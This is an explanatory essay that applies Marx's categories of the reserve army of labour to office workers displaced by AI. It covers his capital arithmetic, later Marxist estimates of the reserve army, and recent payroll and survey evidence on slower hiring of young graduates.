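# Marx's reserve army of labour and workers displaced by AI: which categories would persist

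## Marx's theory of the reserve army and its four categories

The German economist and philosopher Karl Marx (1818–1883) used the term "reserve army of labour" for everyone who is unemployed or only partly employed because employers, investing for profit, do not currently need their labour. His collaborator Friedrich Engels was using the phrase by 1845, and the idea had circulated in the British labour movement since the 1830s. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx added an explanation of where these people come from. He argued that investment in machinery keeps producing them, and that they hold wages down and give employers somebody to hire when business expands. He sorted them into floating, latent and stagnant groups, with pauperism as a fourth category below them.

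Marx also called the reserve army the relative surplus population. He called it "relative" because people are surplus only in relation to the number employers can profitably use, so the surplus can grow even when the population does not. This distinguishes his theory from that of the English economist Thomas Malthus, who attributed surplus workers to too many births.

Most of Marx's examples come from the mills, farms and workhouses of Victorian England. His theory now also applies to office workers such as clerks, programmers and translators, because AI systems can do a good part of their work. A displaced worker is someone whose job has ended because the employer no longer needs a person to do it. In that respect, a translator replaced by a language model is in the same position as a weaver replaced by a power loom. Where displaced office workers would go, and which of the four categories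 would stay large, depends on how Marx defined the categories and on his argument for them.

### How investment produces surplus workers

Capital here means money that a business spends to get more money back. Marx divides it into constant capital, which is spent on equipment and materials, and variable capital, which is spent on wages. The names come from his theory of value, in which only labour adds new value and so only the wage part "varies", but a reader can follow the argument about jobs without accepting that theory. Today, constant capital would include software licences and the computing power a company rents to run an AI model.

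The ratio of constant to variable capital can change for reasons that have nothing to do with technology. If a bad harvest doubles the price of cotton, a mill spends more on materials relative to wages, even though it works exactly as before. Marx therefore distinguishes the technical composition of capital, which is the physical mass of equipment and materials relative to the labour needed to work them, from the value composition, which is the same comparison in money. The organic composition is the ratio of constant to variable capital so far as it reflects the technology in use. It rises when a mill installs a new loom that one person can tend instead of four, but not when cotton becomes more expensive.

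Marx begins with the case in which technology does not change. Each additional £1,000 of investment then requires as many workers as the last, so demand for labour grows as fast as capital. Eventually employers run short of workers and wages rise. He notes that English employers complained of this throughout the fifteenth century and the first half of the eighteenth. Wages can keep rising until they reduce profits so much that owners reinvest less. Hiring then slows and wages fall back. In this scheme, wages depend on the pace of investment, and any influence in the other direction is temporary.

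Technology does not stand still, though, and the rest of the chapter is about what happens when each worker handles more equipment and material. In spinning, by Marx's estimate, half of all capital went on wages at the start of the eighteenth century and an eighth in the 1860s. He works the consequence through with round numbers. A capital of £6,000, half of it going on wages, grows to £18,000, while the wage share falls to 20 per cent:

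- before: £6,000 × 50% = £3,000 in wages
- after: £18,000 × 20% = £3,600 in wages

Capital has tripled from £6,000 to £18,000, while the wage fund has risen by a fifth, from £3,000 to £3,600. If half of capital still went to wages, an extra £1,200 of investment would have produced the same rise, and £18,000 would have paid out £9,000. Instead, the rise took an extra £12,000. Capital had to reach £15,000, two and a half times its starting size, before the wage fund returned to its original level.

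An earlier chapter on machinery in Marx's *Capital Volume One* gives a second example, which counts people. A business spends £500 a week and pays each man £1.

| Weekly capital | Share going on wages | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| £500, before machinery | three-fifths | 300 |
| £500, after machinery | one-fifth | 100 |
| £1,500 | one-fifth | 300 |
| £2,000 | one-fifth | 400 |

Two-thirds of the men lose their jobs at once. If the business then grows fourfold, to £2,000, it employs 100 more people than it did before the dismissals, but 800 fewer than the same capital would have employed under the old method. The number of workers can therefore rise even as it falls relative to capital. This is why Marx could accept that the factories of his day employed more people than ever and still hold that machinery made workers surplus.

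The arithmetic alone does not show that workers will be left without jobs. In the £18,000 example the wage fund grows, so whether anyone is out of work depends on how many more people want jobs by then and what each is paid. If the workforce has grown by a tenth and wages have not changed, employers will be short of workers. Marx must also claim that the number of people seeking work always grows faster than variable capital, and he supports this mainly by arguing that the wage share falls at an accelerating rate. Mergers, joint-stock companies and credit create large firms faster than accumulated profits could, and large firms re-equip on a large scale. Owners also replace worn-out equipment with versions that need fewer people. New capital therefore employs fewer workers for its size, and existing capital sheds some each time it is renewed.

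Marx also concedes that while the wage share in spinning fell from a half to an eighth, the physical quantity of material and equipment that a given amount of spinning labour used up grew many hundred times. The money ratio changed much less than the physical one because machines and cotton had become cheaper. If equipment cheapened fast enough, the wage share would not have to fall at all, and the chapter does not prove that this cannot happen.

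The figures Marx cites are mixed. In one factory inspector's district in the north of England, the same mills ran 11 per cent more looms in 1865 than in 1860 but employed 5½ per cent fewer people, 88,913 against 94,119. The census for England and Wales, which he quotes in a note to chapter 25, shows employment falling between 1851 and 1861 by about 87,000 in agriculture, and from 102,714 to 79,242 in worsted manufacture. Over the same decade, employment rose from 371,777 to 456,646 in cotton-spinning and weaving, and from 183,389 to 246,613 in coal mining. These figures are good evidence that capital sheds workers in some trades while taking them on in others, so that at any moment some people are between jobs, but much weaker evidence that the reserve army as a whole must keep growing. Marx believed that it grows with social wealth and called this the absolute general law of capitalist accumulation,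 but he added that many circumstances modify the law in practice.

### Two ways in

According to Marx, the reserve army grows when employers dismiss workers and when newcomers find it harder to get work through the usual channels. He calls the second process less striking but no less real. A company that stops recruiting juniors adds to the reserve army even if it dismisses nobody, but there is no layoff to record.

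Many economists of Marx's time held that machinery compensates the workers it displaces, because the capital it releases will employ them elsewhere. Marx answers that machinery also sets free the younger workers who would in time have replaced them and the extra recruits the trade would have absorbed as it grew. New investment can draw on all three groups, so the displaced workers may not be among those hired. If it hires only as many people as the machines displaced, total demand for labour has not risen.

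Longer hours, like machines, reduce the number of workers an employer needs. Employers generally prefer to get a given quantity of work from fewer people, since fewer people need fewer tools and less floor space. In 1863, while hundreds of Blackburn cotton workers were idle, the operatives at one mill complained in a pamphlet that the owners had asked them to work twelve to thirteen hours a day. Marx quotes them and concludes that overwork among the employed enlarges the reserve army, whose competition in turn makes the employed accept overwork.

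### What the pool does

Marx gives the reserve army two functions, one of which is to restrain wages. In slack and ordinary times, competition from unemployed people holds down workers' pay, and in a boom it limits their wage demands. His example is English farming in the 1850s, when railways, factories, mines and war drew labourers off the land and weekly wages in Wiltshire rose from 7 to 8 shillings. The farmers brought in machinery and soon had more labourers than they needed, without waiting a generation for more to be born. Economists dispute how far unemployed people lower the pay of others.

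The other function is to supply workers for sudden expansion. Capitalists can turn profit into new plant within months, but Marx points out that even Malthus reckoned extra births take sixteen or eighteen years to reach the labour market. An industry that grows in bursts, as the railways did, needs large numbers of people at short notice without taking them from other industries. Marx quotes Herman Merivale, a former Oxford professor of political economy, who considered what would happen if the nation got rid of its surplus workers by emigration during a crisis. Merivale thought manufacturers would be short of labour as soon as trade revived and would miss the brisk season on which their profits depended. The word "reserve" refers to this function, and it is unclear whether it still fits people displaced today.

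### The four categories

Marx counts every worker as part of the reserve army for as long as he is partly or wholly unemployed. He sets aside changes in the army's size over the business cycle and describes the forms that exist in both good years and bad.

The floating group consists of people who have lost regular jobs and are looking for others. In Marx's example, large workshops employed great numbers of boys until they reached maturity and then discharged most of them, because the work needed many boys and few grown men. Some of those discharged emigrated. Others stayed in the floating group, which grew as the industry grew. Marx adds that people can be unemployed while jobs go unfilled, because the division of labour has tied them to one trade. For example, between 80,000 and 90,000 working people in London lost their jobs in the second half of 1866, and factory inspectors reported in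 the same half-year that much machinery had stood idle for lack of workers.

The latent group consists of people not yet in the job market, or still in a shrinking line of work, who would take other work if it became available. Marx has farm labourers in mind. Once farming is run on capitalist lines, it needs fewer labourers, and later expansion does not bring them back as it may in manufacturing. Part of the rural population is therefore always on the point of moving to the towns. Most of these labourers still have jobs, at the lowest wages, and nobody can tell how many would leave until unusually many jobs open up elsewhere. Census figures give some idea of the movement. Between 1851 and 1861, the population of the towns of England and Wales grew by 17.3 per cent and that of the country parishes by 6.5 per cent.

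Members of the stagnant group have work, but it is very irregular, with long hours and low pay. In 1867 the typical case was the home pieceworker, usually a woman or a girl, who sewed or made lace for a manufacturer through a chain of middlemen. Jonna and Foster (2016), in *Marx's Theory of Working-Class Precariousness*, cite Marx's example of a shirt factory in Londonderry that employed 1,000 people on its premises and another 9,000 scattered across the countryside. Such home work escaped the Factory Acts, and the dispersed workers could hardly organise. Their hours were both irregular and long because orders came in rushes, and the piece rate was so low that a woman had to work most of the day and night while a rush lasted.

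Marx wrote that the stagnant group drew its recruits from industry and agriculture, especially from decaying trades where handicraft was giving way to manufacture, or manufacture to machinery. He also thought the group reproduced itself, because the worst-paid families had the most children. This natural increase has no obvious counterpart among displaced office staff, so a modern stagnant group would have to rely on recruits.

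Pauperism is the condition of people who depend on relief because they cannot find or cannot do paid work. Marx divides paupers into three groups. The first is people who are able to work, whose number rises in every crisis and falls in every revival. The second is orphans and pauper children, whom employers take on quickly and in large numbers in very good years such as 1860. The third is people who are unable to work or have given up: those past working age, the sick, widows, those maimed by machinery, mines and chemical works, and those who could not adapt after a lifetime in one narrow task. English poor-law authorities, who ran the workhouses and paid out relief, listed 877,767 paupers in 1856. The number reached 1,079,382 in 1863, when the American Civil War had cut off supplies of raw cotton, and had fallen to 971,433 by 1865. Marx warned against reading too much into these lists,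 since many of the London poor preferred near-starvation to the workhouse.

Writers often speak of four forms, as Jonna and Foster do, but Marx's text has three forms and then pauperism, which he calls the "lowest sediment" of the surplus population. The wording matters a little, because sediment collects what sinks from above. Marx's farm labourer has one foot "in the swamp of pauperism" while still in work, and a discharged factory hand can end up there too. Pauperism is better understood as a condition into which people from any of the three groups may fall than as a fourth group. Treating all four as categories is convenient, and harmless as long as one remembers that pauperism overlaps with the other three.

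Marx leaves vagabonds, criminals and prostitutes, whom the Victorians called the dangerous classes, out of his three kinds of pauper. Jonna and Foster read him as putting them in the same bottom layer as the paupers, but outside official pauperism. Either way, he does not analyse them as part of the labour supply.

### A test for placing a person today

Four questions are enough to place most people in a category: whether they have paid work, whether it is regular, whether they are looking for a job, and whether they can live without relief. The question about relief has to come first, because a person can be both jobless and on relief. The table below is arranged in the order in which to apply it.

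| Situation | Category |
|---|---|
| Depends on relief because paid work is unavailable or impossible | Pauperism |
| Has work, but irregular and badly paid | Stagnant group |
| Has no work and is looking for a regular job | Floating group |
| Has no work, is not looking, would take a job if one opened up | Latent group |
| Has a regular job in a shrinking line of work and would move | Latent group |
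| Has any other regular job, or does not want one | Outside the reserve army |

The same worker could pass through all four categories. A paralegal whose firm has given document review to an AI system is in the latent group if she still has her job in a department that is not replacing staff who leave, and would go elsewhere given the chance. If she is laid off and applies to other firms, she is in the floating group. If she gives up on firms and takes piecework checking AI output, with a full week of work in March and none in April, she is in the stagnant group. If the piecework ends and she lives on public assistance, she has reached pauperism.

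Some cases are hard to classify. Unemployment insurance earned through a past job is better treated as delayed pay from that job, with "relief" kept for means-tested support and charity. State unemployment insurance did not exist in Marx's England, and if it counted as relief, almost every laid-off employee would enter pauperism with the first payment and the floating group would nearly disappear. A courier who draws a benefit on top of irregular earnings stays in the stagnant group because he has some paid work, though not much. A graduate applying for a first job has not lost one, so she does not strictly fit the definition of the floating group, but it is the closest match because she is looking for work. If she stays at university because there are no openings, she belongs to the latent group.

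Regular part-time work is harder to classify. Marx counts the partly employed as members of the reserve army, but a receptionist who works twenty fixed hours a week and wants forty has neither the irregular employment nor the long hours of the stagnant group. She is placed in that group only because no other category fits better.

The largest omission is people who lose a good job and find a worse one. Suppose the paralegal becomes a full-time hotel receptionist at two-thirds of her old salary. Her work is regular, she is not searching for a job, and she does not live on relief, so under the test she falls outside the reserve army. Economists call this occupational downgrading, meaning re-employment in a regular job that pays less or uses less skill than the one lost. Marx writes that the worker whom industry has used up by middle age either joins the surplus or is "thrust down from a higher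 to a lower step in the scale". He thus treated demotion as an alternative to joining the surplus, and he gave it no category. AI could therefore do a great deal of damage to clerical and professional careers without enlarging any of the four categories, if most of the people displaced took worse jobs but stayed in regular work.

### How later Marxists counted the categories

Marx had pauper lists and a census to work from. Official statisticians now classify the whole adult population every month or quarter, using rules unrelated to his theory. Several Marxist economists have tried to match his categories to the official ones, but they disagree about how the two correspond.

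Magdoff and Magdoff (2004), in *Disposable Workers*, drop the old names and propose five groups for the United States:

- the unemployed, including those who have stopped looking because they cannot find work
- part-timers who want full-time jobs
- self-employed people living on odd jobs who want something steadier
- workers whose jobs are likely to go soon, through a downturn, machinery or relocation abroad
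- people outside the labour force who could work under changed circumstances, such as prisoners and the disabled

Counting only the groups for which they had figures, the Magdoffs put the total at about 14 million people in early 2004, or a tenth of the potential labour force: over 8 million officially unemployed, over 2 million who wanted work but had stopped looking, and some 4 million part-timers. Their most useful addition is the category of threatened workers. These workers still have jobs, but in the Magdoffs' view they know that they are at risk and behave accordingly, so they may accept worse terms well before they lose anything. The Magdoffs also stress how often people move between groups. They cite a newspaper story about a man who lost his job, looked for another, stopped looking, earned a little from self-employment and then took a temporary post at lower pay. An official survey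 would have classified him under several different headings within a few months.

In *The Global Reserve Army of Labor and the New Imperialism* (2011), Foster, McChesney and Jonna estimate the size of the reserve army worldwide using data from the International Labour Organization, the UN labour agency. They equate the floating group with the 218 million officially unemployed. They take the stagnant and latent groups together to correspond to the 1.7 billion people the agency calls vulnerably employed, who work on their own account or unpaid in a family business. They place the pauperised among the 538 million adults aged 25 to 54 who neither work nor look for work, a group that also includes students and others. Together, these groups make up a reserve army of at most 2.4 billion, compared with 1.4 billion wage workers.

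Five years later Jonna and Foster repeated the exercise and got a reserve army of 2.3 billion against an active army of 1.66 billion. This time they assigned vulnerable employment, about 1.5 billion people, to the stagnant group alone. These people left the latent group because Jonna and Foster classified them differently, not because their working lives had changed. Most of them are street traders and small farmers in poor countries who never held a regular job, so the totals are of little use for estimating what happens to displaced office workers. For high-income countries Jonna and Foster put the reserve army at 26 per cent of the available workforce, leaving out part-time and temporary employees.

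The case for counting peasants in the reserve army goes back to Luxemburg's *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913). She objected that each of Marx's categories contains only people whom capitalist production has already used and expelled, and argued that growing industries must also draw on people in non-capitalist classes and countries. Foster and colleagues follow her and regard subsistence farmers as future wage workers. The narrower count, without peasants, is better for tracking displaced employees, because they have by definition already worked for capitalist employers.

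*The Reserve Army of Labour in the Postwar U.S. Economy* (Basu, 2012) has the most careful figures for a single rich country. It uses the monthly American household survey to build four successively wider measures. The first counts only the officially unemployed. The second adds part-timers who want full-time work and people who have looked for a job in the past year but not in the past month. The third adds everyone else outside the labour force who wants a job, and the fourth adds prison and jail inmates. As an average share of the labour force, the first measure rose from 5.15 per cent before 1980 to 6.37 per cent afterwards, and the third rose from 11.51 to 14.14 per cent. The officially unemployed are therefore less than half of the pool on the third measure. All four measures rise in recessions and fall in recoveries, much as Marx described. The survey had no data on the extra groups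 before 1994, so Basu scaled up the unemployment figures for those years by a later average. The wider measures therefore give no independent evidence about those groups before 1994.

Basu says that one can count the latent group only after its members have taken jobs, so he regards even his widest measure as a lower bound.

The most consequential disagreement is over how to classify people who have been out of work so long that they no longer look. Basu puts them in the stagnant group, together with people whose skills are out of date. Foster and colleagues put discouraged workers among the economically inactive, where they also place pauperism. Magdoff and Magdoff count them among the unemployed. Marx's wording counts against Basu, because the stagnant group in *Capital* is part of the active workforce and its members have work, however bad and irregular. By the test above, long-term dropouts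 belong to the latent group if they live on savings or a partner's income and would take a job, and to pauperism if they live on relief. The choice affects any forecast. If many office workers displaced by AI eventually give up searching, an economist who uses Basu's classification will report a growing stagnant group even if nobody has taken any irregular work.

Prisoners raise a similar but smaller difficulty. Magdoff and Magdoff include them in the reserve army, and so does Basu, who argues that they are potentially available for work and that imprisoning them removes some of the downward pressure on wages. Marx left criminals out of his categories. Prisoners matter little to an analysis of displaced professionals, and excluding them keeps the categories closer to Marx's.

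### What it means for a category to persist

A category persists if it stays large, either because people keep entering it or because they seldom leave, so it can persist even if each person stays only briefly. When numbers are steady, the size of a group is the number of people who enter each month multiplied by the average number of months they stay. If 100,000 people a month enter the floating group and each needs three months to find a job, the group has 300,000 members. If only 10,000 a month enter another group but each stays for thirty months, that group also has 300,000 members. Both groups would persist, though most people would pass through the first quickly and get stuck in the second.

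Marx describes some groups that last because new people replace those who leave, and others whose members rarely leave. The factory boys in his floating group emigrated or found other work, and each year's intake replaced them. He calls the rural source of surplus labour "constantly flowing", and the stagnant group "self-perpetuating". His figures for pauperism include both able-bodied people who come and go with the state of trade and the old, the sick and the injured, few of whom ever leave.

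A category that persists because new people keep entering it can last only while there are people left to enter. The flow from the English countryside could continue only while there were farm labourers still to move, and a shrinking occupation can add workers to the latent group only until it stops shrinking. By contrast, a group that people seldom leave can stay large for decades after the last big wave of entrants, until its members retire or die.

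## How AI takes people out of regular office jobs

An office worker usually enters the reserve army because a regular job has ended or never opened up. Suppose an insurance company employs 40 claims clerks and buys an AI system that can do half their work. The company can dismiss 20 clerks. It can also leave posts empty when clerks leave. If 15 per cent quit or retire each year, the office shrinks from 40 to about 21 in four years without dismissals. It can stop taking on trainees and keep its experienced staff. Or it can split the job, with the AI system handling routine claims and a few specialists or lower-paid staff handling the rest.

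Most companies would probably mix these methods, and a count of layoffs registers only the dismissals.

Dismissals get most of the press coverage, but employers' stated reasons for them are unreliable. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, automation may explain some narrow layoffs, while others seem to result from over-hiring during the pandemic or a wish to free cash for AI investment. When employers dismiss workers to free cash, they move money from variable to constant capital before any machine has taken over the work. Marx's ratio of constant to variable capital rises even though the dismissed worker's former colleagues may now be doing the job. Human resources executives see the effect of AI more in merged roles and unfilled posts than in layoffs.

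### Fewer people or cheaper people

Economists often rank occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or change. Exposure predicts job losses poorly because much depends on which tasks AI takes over. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of American clerk whose work looked equally easy to computerise forty years ago.

| | What computers took over | What remained | Wages | Employment |
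|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing, basic arithmetic | Difficult reconciliations, problem-solving | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | Stock tracking, price calculations | Counting and stocking shelves | −13% | +175% |

Accounting software removed the simple part of accounting clerks' work. Fewer people could do what was left, and those who could earned more. Scanners and inventory systems removed the part of inventory clerks' work that needed training, so many more people qualified and competition among them pushed wages down.

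Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise in each task by how specialised the vocabulary in its description was. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 per cent, and employment tended to fall. They do not deny the more familiar effect, in which an occupation that loses tasks loses both jobs and pay, and the two effects can operate together. Expertise cannot account for everything in the table, because online shopping created a huge demand for warehouse staff over the same years and must explain some of the 175 per cent.

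When an AI system settles simple claims in an insurance office, a smaller, better-paid team handles disputes and suspected fraud, and the clerks who cannot do that work have to look for other jobs. If the system instead assesses the damage and calculates the payment, the clerks are left to telephone customers and chase missing documents. The company can then hire almost anyone, at lower pay. An experienced clerk who stays on those terms undergoes occupational downgrading but does not enter the reserve army.

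Marx expected what happened to the inventory clerks to happen to clerks in general. In chapter 17 of *Capital Volume Three*, which Engels edited from Marx's manuscripts and published in 1894, Marx says commercial clerks are among the better-paid wage workers but predicts that their pay will fall, even relative to average labour. He argues that the division of labour in the office reduces what each clerk has to know, while public education teaches languages and commercial practice ever more cheaply, and to people from poorer classes who will accept lower pay. Engels added a footnote about hundreds of German clerks who knew three or four languages each and could not find work in the City of London at 25 shillings a week.

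The chapter does not mention office machines, and Marx does not predict that clerks will disappear. In his theory, clerks help the owner collect profit but do not add to it, so the office is a cost and owners always have a reason to economise on staff. He also thinks owners hire more clerks when they have more business to handle. His forecast concerns clerks' wages more than their number, and the 39 per cent rise in accounting clerks' wages counts against it.

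### What payroll records show

The most detailed evidence on AI and hiring comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using ratings of how far large language models could take on each task, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

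Overall employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth by about 4 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore see no widespread displacement. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was thus 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. This gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10 per cent in the two most exposed fifths.

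The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for these jobs. The rate at which young people left or lost the jobs fell after 2022, by at least as much in the most exposed fifth as in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one contrary study, of Californian unemployment claims, which found signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

The fall in youth employment also varies with how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on requests to its model Claude, classified by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by roughly a further 10 per cent for each standard deviation by which an occupation leaned towards handing tasks over. The effect shrank steadily with age. Leaning towards joint work was not associated with falling youth employment in this way.

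These results don't fit one of Autor and Thompson's predictions well. They expect AI to lower the pay of junior programmers, whose most expert task is writing basic code, and perhaps to increase the number of people who enter the field. So far, the number of young people in exposed occupations has dropped and base pay has hardly changed. The prediction could still come true, since employers may be slow to cut starting salaries. The payroll data also exclude bonuses and shares, which would be easier to cut.

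It is harder to establish how much of the gap is due to AI. Adjusting for interest rates or remote work changes the estimate little, and leaving out computer occupations changes it even less. But adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the shortfall between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. Exposure and education are very hard to separate, because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to AI's true effect.

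The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall in hiring to AI. According to SIEPR, two other studies date the fall in AI-exposed jobs to the months after the US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline became notable only in 2024. That is a more plausible date for an effect of AI, because the models of 2022 could do little office work unaided. The exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic, which accounts for some of the later fall. But they were back to their pre-pandemic position by late 2022, and young people's employment in them kept falling for more than three years.

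The payroll sample also contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. For young workers from 2022 to 2024, a national census survey shows a gap of only 2.2 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many office careers begin, the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. The finding is therefore much firmer for this kind of office work than for young Americans in general.

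### Why unemployment figures look calmer

SIEPR compares unemployment rates for workers of all ages and finds no sign that AI-exposed workers are doing worse than others. Since 2022 the rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The brief's exposure index differs from the main one in the payroll study, but that probably doesn't explain the different findings, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same index as the brief and still found a fall in employment among young workers.

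The two sets of figures cover different people. The survey behind the unemployment rates classifies unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked is missing from every exposure group. If she takes a job in a shop, she counts as employed in a less exposed occupation. Workers aged 22 to 25 also make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so losing a fifth of them would reduce the total by 2 per cent at most. SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, a larger rise than in either exposure group.

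French evidence helps explain how hiring can fall without shrinking a company. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist the work. Terminations of contracts had also fallen, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. If a firm of 1,000 people used to hire 100 and lose 100 a year, and now hires 60 and loses 60, it still employs 1,000, but 40 fewer people join it each year.

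According to French press reports on the central bank's research, junior hiring in office occupations fell by 28 per cent (Journal du Net, *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA*, 2026), and there were 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29 (Le Monde Informatique, *IA générative*).

The evidence from Canada is more mixed. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is responsible for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. But the Bank of Canada found that, since 2019, unemployed people in highly exposed occupations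 have had more trouble finding work than others, while the rates at which the two groups lose or leave jobs have stayed about equal.

The studies' results may differ partly because they cover different age groups. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the deterioration in Canada's youth job market since early 2023 was worst among teenagers, whose unemployment rate exceeded 20 per cent by mid-2026. Few 15- to 19-year-olds apply for office careers, so a general shortage of jobs for teenagers could dominate the youth figures and hide a smaller change among graduates. The Bank of Canada's trend also begins three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have started it.

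The common finding across the three countries is slower hiring without a wave of dismissals. This is compatible with stable headcounts and unemployment that has risen by almost the same amount in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Marx treated slower hiring as a less striking way than dismissal for workers to enter the reserve army.

### The young in the mill and in the office

The factories Marx described kept the young and discharged adults, whereas American payroll records show firms keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer young people. The difference lies in what each machine replaces. A power loom made a grown man's strength and training unnecessary, so a mill owner could use a boy who cost less. A language model is good at applying written knowledge, which is most of what a recent graduate has to offer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this codified knowledge and contrast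 it with tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and from coworkers. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, while experienced workers did better in those that depend on tacit knowledge. Only the second association remains after controlling for education.

How long experience will protect workers is disputed. Older software could follow only rules that a programmer had spelled out, so it could not do work that people do by feel. Autor and Thompson point out that modern AI learns from examples, much as an apprentice does, and can acquire tacit knowledge too. They recall that in chess, teams of humans and computers briefly played better than either alone, until the humans no longer improved the computers' play. On that view, senior staff are safe only until the models improve. Experience may already protect some workers less than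 others, since in occupations with few graduates, the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs extends to workers up to the age of 30.

Companies also have to replace senior staff when they retire, and they cannot all hire experienced people from elsewhere. A mill that took on new boys each year and needed few adults never had this problem. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, residencies and similar schemes to fill the gap if the shortage becomes serious, though trainees might have to work unpaid or pay for their own training.

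The reversal also changes who enters the reserve army, because graduates who can't get hired, unlike discharged factory workers, have not lost a job.

### A data centre as a test of Marx's ratio

Marx expected wages to take a shrinking share of capital as technology advanced, and AI data centres are an extreme example. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, compares this cost with the 50 to 150 people who work in such a centre once it is running. The United States has about $700,000 of fixed assets per worker. At that rate, $8.2 billion would support more than 10,000 jobs elsewhere, against about 100 permanent jobs in the data centre,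 each requiring some $82 million of capital.

The comparison leaves out the engineers elsewhere who develop the models and the thousands of people who make the chips and put up the buildings, although the construction jobs are temporary. One extreme industry also doesn't show that the ratio is rising across the economy. Oil refineries, too, have few workers for their cost. Krugman, citing a later estimate by Van Nieuwerburgh, expects data centres to absorb more than $10 trillion through 2032. About 160 million Americans are in work, so capital of $700,000 per worker comes to roughly $112 trillion. Adding $10 trillion would raise capital per worker by about 9 per cent, and by less if the chips wear out or become obsolete before 2032. By comparison, Marx's figures for spinning imply a sevenfold rise in his ratio.

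Krugman fears a larger loss because he thinks data centres crowd out other investment. He calculates that the same money, invested in average businesses, would have employed about ten million more people. He expects this loss to lower wages more than it raises unemployment. His conclusion depends on whether the money would otherwise have been invested elsewhere. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that AI infrastructure accounted for nearly all measured growth in US output in the last quarter of 2025, which could mean that it was taking investment from other industries or that they would have stagnated anyway.

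For displaced office workers, the spending of the companies that use AI is more relevant than the data centre itself. Suppose each of the 40 claims clerks earns $50,000 and the office spends $400,000 a year on equipment and software. The company adds $300,000 of compute, the computing power that the AI system needs, and keeps 25 clerks:

- before: $400,000 constant, $2,000,000 variable, a ratio of 0.20
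- after: $700,000 constant, $1,250,000 variable, a ratio of 0.56

The ratio has nearly tripled, as Marx would expect. If the price of compute then halves, the money ratio falls to 0.44, even though none of the 15 clerks has returned. Cheaper machinery had the same effect in Marx's day, but compute has been getting cheaper much faster than looms ever did.

### Whether other jobs make up for the loss

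Krugman says his argument follows David Ricardo, the English economist who in 1821 gave up his earlier view that machinery benefits every class. That view survives as the compensation argument, which holds that technology that removes jobs in one place creates them elsewhere.

When AI reduces the labour needed to make a product, lower prices can increase demand enough to preserve or add jobs. If AI halves the labour in a piece of software and customers respond by buying twice as much, programmers keep their jobs. If customers buy more than twice as much, employment grows. The effect depends on the product. Companies may want much more software when it is cheaper, but cheaper claims processing will not cause motorists to have more accidents. New jobs would then depend on the insurer's customers spending the money they save on something else, and those jobs would be in other trades.

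New kinds of work are the other source of replacement jobs. Autor and Thompson report that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. They consider it a fallacy that people will run out of new skills to master.

Marx replied with an example in *Capital Volume One*. A carpet manufacturer pays 100 workers £30 a year each and spends £3,000 on raw materials. He dismisses 50 of them and spends their £1,500 in wages on a machine. That money is now tied up in the machine, so it can't employ the 50 elsewhere. If the machine costs only £1,000, the remaining £500 could employ about 16 of them, and fewer once the owner buys tools and materials for them. The dismissed workers also stop spending their wages, so other people lose their jobs too.

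Marx's example is weaker than it looks. He keeps spending on raw materials at £3,000, so the factory makes no more carpets than before and cheaper carpets cannot attract more buyers. A machine that lasts ten years also saves £1,500 in wages every year for a single purchase, and the owner or his customers will spend the difference on something. In the insurance office, wages fall by $750,000 and other costs rise by $300,000. The remaining $450,000 would pay nine of the 15 missing clerks, a much higher proportion than Marx's 16 in 50. But the company does not have to spend that money on clerks or any other wages.

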